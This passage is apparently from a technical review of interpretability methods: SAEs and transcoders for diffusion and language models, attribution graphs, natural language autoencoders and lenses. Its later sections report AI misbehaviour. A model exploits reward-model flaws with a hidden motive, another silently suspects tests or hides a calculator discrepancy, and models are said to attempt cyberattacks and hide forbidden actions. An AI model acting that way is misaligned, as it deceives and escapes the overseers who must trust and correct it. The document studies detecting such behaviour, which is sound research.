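Prompts can sometimes get around the erasure. In one attack, an optimiser searches for five extra tokens to put before the prompt. This lowered SAEmnesia's unlearning accuracy from 97.6% to 57.5%, and from 91.1% to 56.2% with patch replacement. Some attacks counted as successful may not bring the object back. Cywiński and Deja found that when an object disappears and nothing takes its place, the classifier's predictions become largely random, and an attack counts as successful if the prediction happens to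 match the erased object. In their test of SAeUron, successful attacks barely raised the images' CLIP similarity to the erased object, from 0.233 to 0.240.

Changing the weights doesn't guarantee erasure either. Cywiński and Deja argue that fine-tuning often only masks a concept, which leaves the model open to the same kind of attack.

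## Diffusion transformers: finding the right feature for an edit

The erasure methods find horse features by comparing pictures of horses with other pictures. But someone who wants to turn a dress red usually has only the request. An SAE for an image model may have 18,000 or 64,000 unnamed features, and the user needs one that makes things red. Researchers have mostly found such features by captioning every feature or by comparing the model's activations for the original picture with those for the desired one. Captions take work and can be wrong, and the comparison requires a picture that already shows the red dress.

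Recent work on this problem uses diffusion transformers. They keep one activation for each position in the picture at every layer, so a user can apply a feature to a chosen region even though there is no bottleneck to edit.

### Dead features in FLUX

*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko et al., 2025) trained SAEs on FLUX.1 Schnell, a 12-billion-parameter model that can generate an image in one step. The first SAEs explained over 60% of the variance, but more than 99% of their features were dead. FLUX's activations vary far more along a few dozen directions than along the rest, so the SAEs captured only those directions.

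If one unit typically varies by 100 and another by 1, a 10% error in the large one adds 10² = 100 to the squared error, while ignoring the small one adds about 1. The SAE therefore has almost no reason to learn what the small unit represents, even if it is something we want to edit, such as hats. Shabalin and colleagues rotated the activations to their principal directions, subtracted the mean and divided each direction by its spread. This brought the share of dead features below 30%. Skipping the rotation worked about as well.

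They then had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash look at pictures with a feature's active area marked in blue, write a description, and judge whether the description fitted other pictures. SAE features generally scored higher than neurons, although a few neurons scored extremely well. Features from ITDA, a faster method that fills its dictionary with recorded activations instead of training one, also generally scored higher than neurons. When inspected by eye, ITDA's features mostly represented colours, textures and regions, while the SAE's mostly represented objects such as hats and faces. The scores didn't reflect this difference, which matters for edits such as adding a hat.

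Steering worked only when the prompt suited the feature. An anime feature changed the picture for "A cartoon" but had no effect on "A person". Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless it relates to what the earlier layers have already built. They also steered only the first five of seven denoising steps, because steering all seven left visible artefacts. The SAEs were trained only on activations from the first step, when the image is pure noise, so their directions may not have worked well at later steps. The total amount of steering over seven steps may also have been too large.

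### Telling the dictionary which step it is

Surkov and colleagues reused one dictionary at every step, and Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate one for each stage. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, instead trained a single SAE that takes the step number $t$ into account. Before encoding an activation $x$, it computes

$$x_{\text{mod}}=x\,(1+\text{scale}(t))+\text{shift}(t)$$

A small network supplies the scale and the shift. Each activation is multiplied by one plus the scale, and then the shift is added. Suppose the same property has an activation of 2 at a noisy step and 6 at a late one. If the scale is 2 at the noisy step and 0 at the late one, with no shift, both activations become 6, and a single feature can represent the property at both steps.

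Huang and colleagues trained such SAEs on all 28 layers of PixArt-α, another diffusion transformer. On images held out from training, the adjustment reduced the mean squared error from 0.0126 to 0.0102. The cosine similarity, which measures how well the reconstruction matches the activation's direction, barely changed, rising from 0.962 to 0.964. A simpler change, training a plain SAE on a random sixteenth of the positions in each image, had raised the similarity much more, from 0.935 to 0.962.

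To see how the remaining errors affect images, Huang and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions. On FLUX.1 Dev, a slower model from the same family as Schnell, FID rose only from 10.09 to 10.13, but a score for giving objects the colours named in the prompt fell from 0.612 to 0.549. FID compares whole collections of images, so it can barely change even when a dress comes out blue instead of red. The effect also depended on the layer. In an early layer of PixArt-α, the score on complex prompts dropped from 0.412 to 0.141. In the penultimate layer, where Huang and colleagues made their edits, TIDE matched prompts slightly better than a plain SAE on five of six scores but had a worse FID (7.64 against 7.34).

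To find the features for a property, they collected 1,000 images that showed it and averaged the activations. They found features for beaks, windows and shadows, and by changing features they could remove Rococo ornament from a building or make a boy look older. In a preprint, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that the edits didn't yet match those of highly optimised methods when quality matters most. Collecting 1,000 images is also a lot of work for a simple edit, such as making a dress red.

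### From a text query to a direction

*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) replaces the 1,000 images with a short phrase. An SAE direction and a phrase can't be compared directly, so D-Scope connects them through images. It describes each feature by the image patches that activate it, and uses SigLIP 2, which, like CLIP, encodes images and text in a shared space.

The preparation happens once for each dictionary:

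1. Generate 10,000 images and record where in each one a feature is most active.
2. Keep the 64 images with the strongest activations and cut out a small square around the most active position in each.
3. Encode the 64 patches with SigLIP 2 and average the results, giving more weight to patches with stronger activations.

If $e_{ij}$ is the encoding of patch $j$ for feature $i$, scaled to length 1, and $a_{ij}$ is the feature's activation there, the average is

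$$v_i=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{64}a_{ij}\,e_{ij}}{\big\lVert\sum_{j=1}^{64}a_{ij}\,e_{ij}\big\rVert}$$

Xu and colleagues call this the feature's visual centroid. A feature active in fewer than 64 of the images gets no entry in the index, so a search cannot find it.

When a user asks for a red dress, D-Scope encodes the phrase as a vector $t(\text{red dress})$ of length 1 and looks for the most similar centroid. But the phrase contains "dress", so the best match may be a feature for dresses of any colour. D-Scope can therefore subtract the encoding of the plain object first:

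$$r=\frac{t(\text{red dress})-t(\text{dress})}{\lVert t(\text{red dress})-t(\text{dress})\rVert},\qquad i^\star=\arg\max_i\; r\cdot v_i$$

Suppose the shared space has two dimensions. A dress feature has the centroid (1, 0) and a red feature has (0, 1). The text "dress" is at (1, 0) and "red dress" is at (0.8, 0.6). Matching the full phrase gives the dress feature 0.8 and the red feature 0.6, so D-Scope would wrongly pick the dress feature. Subtracting "dress" leaves (−0.2, 0.6), and scaling that to length 1 gives (−0.32, 0.95), so the red feature now scores higher. If the prompt had already specified a green dress, D-Scope would subtract "green dress" instead.

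The edit itself adds the chosen feature's decoder direction to the activations of the dress:

$$h'_{t,p}=h_{t,p}+M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat u$$

Here $h_{t,p}$ is the activation at step $t$ and position $p$, and $\hat u$ is the decoder direction scaled to length 1. A segmentation network produces the mask $M_p$, which is 1 on the dress and 0 elsewhere. $R(t)$ is the typical length of an activation at step $t$, measured on 200 unedited images, so a strength $\rho$ of 0.15 adds a vector 15% as long as a typical activation. Xu and colleagues tried ten strengths from 0.05 to 1.5. At the top of that range, the added vector is longer than a typical activation, which risks producing the out-of-distribution activations that spoiled many erasures.

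Before making the edit, a user can check the chosen feature by looking at the patches that activate it. If they show red cars, red flowers and red curtains, the feature probably responds to red. But the patches don't show what the feature's decoder direction produces, and in language models, features chosen by what activates them often steered poorly.

### Accurate dictionaries with few usable features

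The index can only contain regularly active features, so Xu and colleagues examined how training affects feature activity. They trained 150 SAEs, one for each combination of two generators, five layers, three SAE designs and five ways of preparing the input. Both generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, produce an image in one step, and each SAE had 18,432 features.

One SAE on an early layer of Nitro explained 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its features. It is excellent for compressing activations but gives a user hardly any features to work with. The first FLUX SAEs had much the same problem. In general, SAEs on late layers reconstructed activations less accurately than those on early layers, but used more of their features.

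Xu and colleagues found that starting an SAE from the average activation often helped and took little extra compute. A standard SAE starts from zero and has to learn that average along with everything else. With the change, one design went from 3,661 searchable features to 15,754 in the middle layer of SANA-Sprint. The dictionaries with the fewest searchable features also gave the weakest edits. Among the other dictionaries, having more searchable features didn't reliably help, and on Nitro it tended to go with weaker edits.

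### What the 86% measures

Xu and colleagues wrote 1,000 cases to test the edits, with 100 target properties in ten contexts each. The properties cover colour, material, pattern, local appearance, and state or shape. In half of the contexts, the original prompt leaves the property open. In the other half, it asks for something else, such as a green dress when the target is another colour. The target score is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the edited region and the phrase describing the target property. A second score, based on LPIPS, measures how much the rest of the picture changes.

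They compared D-Scope with a reference method that has access to the desired result. The reference method generates a second picture from a prompt that describes the edit, averages the activations over the target region in each picture, and uses the difference as its steering direction. This is difference-in-means steering with a single pair of examples. The table shows the average gains in thousandths. For SANA, the slower model from which SANA-Sprint derives, they used SANA-Sprint's dictionaries.

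| Generator | Full phrase | Plain object subtracted | Same, best dictionary | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 21.8 | 30.6 | 33.4 | 38.8 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 17.9 | 19.9 | 22.6 | 29.0 |
| SANA | 19.8 | 28.4 | 30.0 | 34.8 |

The best dictionaries reach 86%, 78% and 86% of the reference's gain with only one feature and no target picture. The averages over all 15 dictionaries are 79%, 69% and 82%. Subtracting the plain object helped in all 45 comparisons. Colours and patterns were fairly easy to change, while opening an umbrella or making a rose bloom was harder.

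These figures flatter the method, because Xu and colleagues chose the best of the ten strengths separately for every picture, after seeing the scores. An invented pair of cases shows how much this can matter:

| Strength | Gain, dress | Gain, table |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 30 | −10 |
| 0.30 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.50 | −10 | 30 |

Choosing the best strength for each case gives an average gain of 30. Using the same strength for both gives an average of only 10, whichever strength is chosen. A person editing interactively can try several strengths and keep the best picture, so the procedure is reasonable for that use. But it can make even a useless direction look helpful, because the highest of ten noisy scores will usually be above zero. The benchmark doesn't include a random direction for comparison, so we can't tell how large this effect is.

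The reference method got the same choice of strengths, which makes the comparison fairer, but the selection can still inflate the ratio. If the real gains were 20 and 30 and the selection added 5 to each, the ratio would rise from 67% to 71%. SigLIP 2 also finds the feature, chooses the strength and scores the result. A feature that produces images SigLIP 2 scores highly for "wooden table" therefore has an advantage that it might not have with human judges.

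On Nitro, generating a new picture from the rewritten prompt gained 36.4, compared with 29.0 for the reference, so the reference isn't an upper limit either. But the new prompt changed much more of the surroundings. On SANA-Sprint, its LPIPS distance outside the target region was 0.393, compared with 0.166 for the best dictionary and 0.147 for the reference. The feature is clearly better than a plain prompt at preserving the surroundings, although Xu and colleagues didn't compare it with editing methods designed to preserve the original, such as Prompt-to-Prompt.

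The surroundings change because the mask restricts only where the direction is added, and later attention layers carry information from the dress to the rest of the picture. In one red-dress example, doubling the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 didn't improve the target score but nearly doubled the change outside the dress. Choosing the strength only to maximise the target score would mean accepting a lot of extra damage for a tiny improvement. It would be more useful to report the gain at a fixed limit on outside change, or at one strength chosen on separate pictures.

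Features from the same dictionaries were also much more reliable for detecting concepts than for controlling them. Xu and colleagues used 77 labelled images to choose a feature for nudity. On 118 new images, a random nude picture activated it more than a random non-nude one about 98% of the time. When they suppressed features for artistic styles, the results varied widely by style and model. According to a classifier, the mosaic style disappeared from every test picture in SANA-Sprint, but neon lines disappeared from only 2.5%. In Nitro, mosaic disappeared from 32.5% and neon lines from 90%.

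### Pitch, loudness and timbre

Whether a table looks more wooden is partly a matter of opinion, but the pitch of a note can be measured. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) used such measurements to label musical features. They trained SAEs on the compressed codes that a separate autoencoder produces for audio generators, not on the generators' own layers.

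They measured pitch, loudness and timbre over time in about 31 hours of recordings. They used standard tracking software for pitch and the signal's energy for loudness. For timbre, the quality that distinguishes a flute from a trumpet, they used the spectral centroid, which is the average frequency weighted by amplitude. For example, a sound with amplitude 3 at 200 Hz and amplitude 1 at 1,000 Hz has a centroid of (3 × 200 + 1 × 1,000)/4 = 400 Hz. The centroid measures how bright a sound is, which is only part of timbre, since two equally bright instruments can still sound different.

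They divided pitch into 66 classes and timbre and loudness into 20 each, then trained linear classifiers to predict the class from the SAE features. Accuracy was 75% to 87% for pitch and 17% to 46% for timbre. For loudness, it was 56% to 63% with one of the three audio encoders and 17% to 49% with the other two.

To move a sound towards a class, Paek and colleagues added that class's classifier weights to the SAE features, rescaled them and decoded the result. In one example, a chord from a chorale, pushing towards a particular pitch, loudness or brightness mainly changed the intended property, but they didn't report averages over many recordings. The weights also come from a classifier trained only to detect these properties, and a single pitch label doesn't suit a chord well because a chord contains several pitches.

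Paek and colleagues also followed the three properties while DiffRhythm, a model that generates whole songs, turned noise into music over 32 steps. For each property, they averaged the classifier's output over the song and measured how far it had moved from its starting value towards its final one:

$$s_t=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|p_{t,k}-p_{0,k}|}{|p_{T,k}-p_{0,k}|}$$

Here $p_{t,k}$ is the probability of class $k$ at step $t$, $K$ is the number of classes and $T$ is the last step. If the probability of one pitch starts at 0.02, ends at 0.10 and is now at 0.08, it has gone 0.06/0.08, or 75%, of the way. Over 500 prompts, pitch settled first, around step 21, followed by timbre and then loudness. Paek and colleagues describe loudness as unresolved even at the end. Since the formula always gives 1 at the last step, this must mean loudness was still changing until then.

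The order resembles the way image models determine composition before detail, but the classifiers may not measure it reliably. They were trained on clean recordings rather than partly denoised samples, and the loudness and timbre classifiers were often wrong even on clean audio. The researchers also only observed DiffRhythm, leaving steering it during generation to future work.

### Steering text that appears all at once

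A diffusion language model starts with a row of masked tokens and fills them in over many steps, often several at a time. An SAE can be trained on positions that are already filled or on those still masked. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of SAE on Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. Language models wrote and tested the feature labels, much as in Anthropic's study of Sonnet.

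For steering, they added the feature's direction at each of 30 denoising steps. In Dream they did this at every position, and in LLaDA only at those still masked. They scored the text by

$$S=C+0.3\,P$$

where $C$ is the gain in a score for the concept and $P$ is the relative drop in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Suppose steering raises the concept score by 0.3 but increases perplexity from 20 to 30. Then $P$ is −0.5 and $S$ is 0.15.

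Wang and colleagues conclude that these features often steer better than features in ordinary language models, typically by a factor of two to ten in deep layers. The results for Dream and Qwen-2.5-7B, an autoregressive model of the same size, are less consistent. In the deepest layer tested, Dream's better SAE scored 0.38 and Qwen's scored −0.02, which makes a ratio meaningless. In the next-deepest layer tested, the scores were 0.24 and 0.15, and in a middle layer Qwen led 0.14 to 0.11. The models and dictionaries also differ, so this comparison can't establish that repeated steering causes the improvement. Low perplexity is also an imperfect sign of quality, because text that repeats one word is very predictable.

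### Labels that someone can check

Pitch is the easiest of these labels to verify. The label C5 implies a frequency of about 523 Hz, so anyone with a tuner can check an edited note without knowing anything about the network. Measuring the sound can also reveal side effects, such as a note that became louder. Timbre is harder to verify because the measurement is only a proxy for a broader quality.

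A written description of a text feature can also be tested, because it predicts which new texts will activate the feature. But this tests only what the feature detects, and both the prediction and the concept score usually depend on another model's judgement. D-Scope shows users patches instead of a written label so they can judge for themselves, but they may disagree about what 64 patches have in common.

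The labels that are easiest to check cover only a small part of what people want to change. No instrument measures whether a chair looks wooden or a rose is in full bloom. But researchers could measure some visual properties, as Paek and colleagues did with pitch. For the 200 of D-Scope's 1,000 cases that involve colour, they could compare the hue of the pixels inside the mask before and after the edit. This would test whether the dress turned red without relying on the network that chose the feature.

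## Circuit tracing: how features combine to produce an output

Even a perfectly labelled list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from its input to its output. When Templeton and colleagues switched off Sonnet's features for Kobe Bryant, California and capitals one at a time, each change weakened the answer "Sacramento". This didn't show whether the Bryant feature activated the California feature or whether each affected the answer separately. This matters for control because if one feature activates another, changing the first also changes the second. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) reported that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

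Circuit tracing is a way to find the connections through which a model's features produce a result. A circuit consists of those features and their connections.

### Transcoders

Features in different layers are hard to connect because feedforward networks (blocks of neurons) lie between them. For example, if a neuron outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, and feature A adds 2 to that input while feature B subtracts 3, the neuron outputs 2 when only A is active but zero when both are. A's effect therefore depends on B. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) points out that an SAE feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own threshold, so it is difficult to trace how an earlier feature influences a later one through the block.

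A transcoder avoids this by imitating the whole block. An SAE rebuilds an activation from itself, while a transcoder receives the block's input $x$ and predicts the block's output:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat y=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises the difference between $\hat y$ and the real output, with a sparsity penalty on the feature strengths $z$ as in an SAE. Each feature reads from the input along its encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and writes to the output along its decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$).

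In the simplest case, the connection between two features is the dot product of the earlier one's decoder vector and the later one's encoder vector. If these are (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0.5), the connection is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. When the earlier feature has a strength of 3, it adds 3 to the later feature's input. Each feature still has a threshold, but only one, applied after all the contributions are added up.

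### A small attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how features contribute to one another and to the output for a single prompt. To build it, researchers replace each feedforward block with its transcoder and add back the transcoder's error, which leaves the activations unchanged. They also freeze the attention weights at their values for that prompt. Each feature's value before its threshold is applied is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, transcoder errors and the input.

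Suppose a model has read a line of verse about a carrot that ends in "grab it", and a feature for "rabbit" is active at a strength of 4:

| Source | Strength | Connection | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature for the rhyme sound | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Feature for carrots | 4 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Feature for vegetables | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Transcoder error | – | – | 0.7 |
| Constant | – | – | −0.2 |
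| Total | | | 4.0 |

The same calculation applies to the rhyme feature. If 1.8 of its 2 units come from the words "grab it" and 0.2 from another error, then those words account for 2.7, or 90%, of its contribution to "rabbit".

The graph predicts that switching off the rhyme feature would reduce "rabbit" from 4 to 1. But in the full model, this change could also activate other features or redirect attention. The graph doesn't account for either effect, so researchers have to test its predictions by intervening in the model itself.

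### Rhymes chosen in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, writes rhyming couplets. Given the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that predicts one token at a time might write most of the line before looking for a rhyme, or it might choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

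The evidence favoured the second explanation. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before Haiku began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they also added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green", although it no longer rhymed. The earlier words changed to suit the new ending, so the candidate word on the line break affected the whole line.

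Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation from their graphs for only about a quarter of their prompts, so the published examples show what the method can do when it works. Even in a good graph, the error terms show how much the transcoders missed but not what they missed. Freezing attention also leaves part of the mechanism out of the graph. In the couplet, a graph can show that information travels from the line break to the final word, but not why the model attends to the line break at that moment.

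### DifFRACT and image generation

Mazur and colleagues applied circuit tracing to FLUX.1 Schnell, the diffusion transformer whose SAEs at first had mostly dead features. In its first 19 blocks, text and image tokens have separate feedforward networks and exchange information only through attention. The researchers trained one transcoder for text and one for images in each of the first 16 blocks. Like the SAEs in *TIDE*, these transcoders take the denoising step into account. In separate tests at three depths, the transcoders were about as accurate as, or slightly more accurate than, SAEs with the same number of active features.

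Building a graph took about 40 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, and each graph explains a single feature at one position and one step. The researchers traced 20 image features at all four steps. On average, the text accounted for 90% of the attribution at the first step and 5% at the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of pictures, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it.

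The graphs also revealed features that affect an object without being active on its name, so a search for features active on the name would miss them. For pictures of a baseball bat, Mazur and colleagues compared features active on "baseball bat" with features active on related words such as "batter" and "glove". Suppressing the related-word features left a plain wooden stick or something similar in 87.5% of pictures. Suppressing the "baseball bat" features did so in 27.1% of pictures, and more often replaced or removed the object.

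Another graph contained a text feature that was active on "dog" and had negative connections to cat features. If it suppresses them, turning a dog into a cat might require changing this feature as well as the dog features. Inverting this feature alone produced no cats in 36 pictures, suppressing only the dog features produced one, and doing both produced 13. However, the separate changes used a multiplier of −60, while the combined change used −20 and −30, so the strength may account for some of the difference.

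The most careful comparison concerned colours. When asked for a white stop sign, FLUX often draws a red one. Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for red together with three companion features, which they chose in different ways. The percentages cover eight prompts with 30 random seeds each:

| How they chose the companions | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
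| No intervention | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature alone | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Often active together with red | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

Using the graph produced the requested colour more often than using features that are often active together with red, but the difference was not statistically significant. The graph did destroy fewer objects. Nearly all of its failures of this kind came from one prompt, for a blue strawberry, where it destroyed the strawberry with all 30 random seeds. It destroyed only about three objects in the other 210 pictures. One person labelled the images without knowing which method had produced them. On two other diffusion transformers, with an AI model as the judge, the graph had a larger lead for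 the requested colour and also destroyed fewer objects.

These interventions used a multiplier of −80, far outside the normal activations that the graph describes, so their success doesn't confirm the size of the graph's connections. The graphs were also far from complete. For image features, other features accounted for 46% of what the graph was meant to explain, and error terms accounted for 30%. For text features, the share from features was 84%.

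### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) observes that the outputs of SAEs and attribution graphs still need interpreting. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary sentences rather than listing its parts or the connections between them.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build an NLA from two copies of the model they want to study. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ and writes a description. The reconstructor, which uses only the earlier layers, reads the description and tries to rebuild $h$. Training minimises

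$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h))\rVert^2$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on ordinary summaries of the texts that had produced the activations, and later penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. In early experiments without the summaries, some descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To check for a hidden code in the finished NLAs, they paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French. Reconstruction got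 only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The researchers then returned to the carrot couplet with the larger model Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions of the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the descriptions, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the resulting activations. Steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

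Because the edited description contained "mouse", the vector might simply have promoted that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when steered with a random vector, although the edit didn't specify which number to produce.

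### What NLAs found in audits

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA descriptions mentioned a Russian-speaking user long before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some with prompts that had been translated into English but answers that had not. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for "ends with 91" were active while Opus was reading the question.

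Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus suspected a test without mentioning it. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the response if any of them indicated such a suspicion. More than 5% of responses were flagged in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten, Opus never voiced the suspicion. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. But because one description is enough to flag a response, even rare mistakes matter. If one description in a thousand wrongly indicated suspicion, independently of the others, about 5% of responses would be flagged. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate, which suggests that the method measures more than such mistakes. The researchers recommend using it only for comparisons, because the percentages don't show how strongly the model suspects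 a test.

In another test, AI agents investigated a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Agents with an NLA could identify Haiku's hidden motive of exploiting these flaws without access to the training data. SAEs revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the motive that connected them.

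The NLA's success is harder to interpret because some of its explanation may have come from the verbaliser's own training instead of the activation. The verbaliser began as a copy of the altered Haiku, whose training had included documents about the supposed flaws. Running the same verbaliser on activations from an unaltered Haiku would help to separate the two sources.

NLA descriptions contain some made-up claims. For a text about the records of a Korean dynasty, one description named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were correct more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but there is no such check for claims about what the model believes. They therefore treat NLAs mainly as a source of hypotheses to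 test by other means.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, which describes the concepts a layer represents in words instead of sentences. For each layer, they average the Jacobian of the model's later computation over many token positions, then use the resulting linear map to read out the words. These words need not appear in the prompt or come next in the answer.

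The lens finds representations that Anthropic calls the J-space. Once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. This is evidence that the representations cause some of the model's behaviour, but it also means the lens leaves out most of what a language model does.

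Averaging can hide a real effect. Suppose that raising a unit promotes "France" by 2 at nine positions, but a noisy calculation at a tenth gives −28. The average is −1, so a lens that uses this average would get the direction wrong. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. It groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, the new lens was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They describe the work as preliminary.

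### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic announced that its interpretability team had shifted its main focus over the previous year. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team's earlier goal was to fully understand models by breaking them into interpretable components and explaining how these interact. The team now concentrates more on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

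Lindsey's team wants to detect misaligned behaviour from activations during training and deployment, partly because people may become less able to monitor models by reading what they write. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

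Another reason is that models have already misbehaved in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators need to know why a model acted as it did. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's future behaviour.

These are reasons to work on urgent problems, and none of them implies that decomposition has failed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for testing methods on measurable tasks linked to concrete safety goals instead of pursuing a complete understanding. His examples included Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, where simple activation steering had worked better than complex methods.
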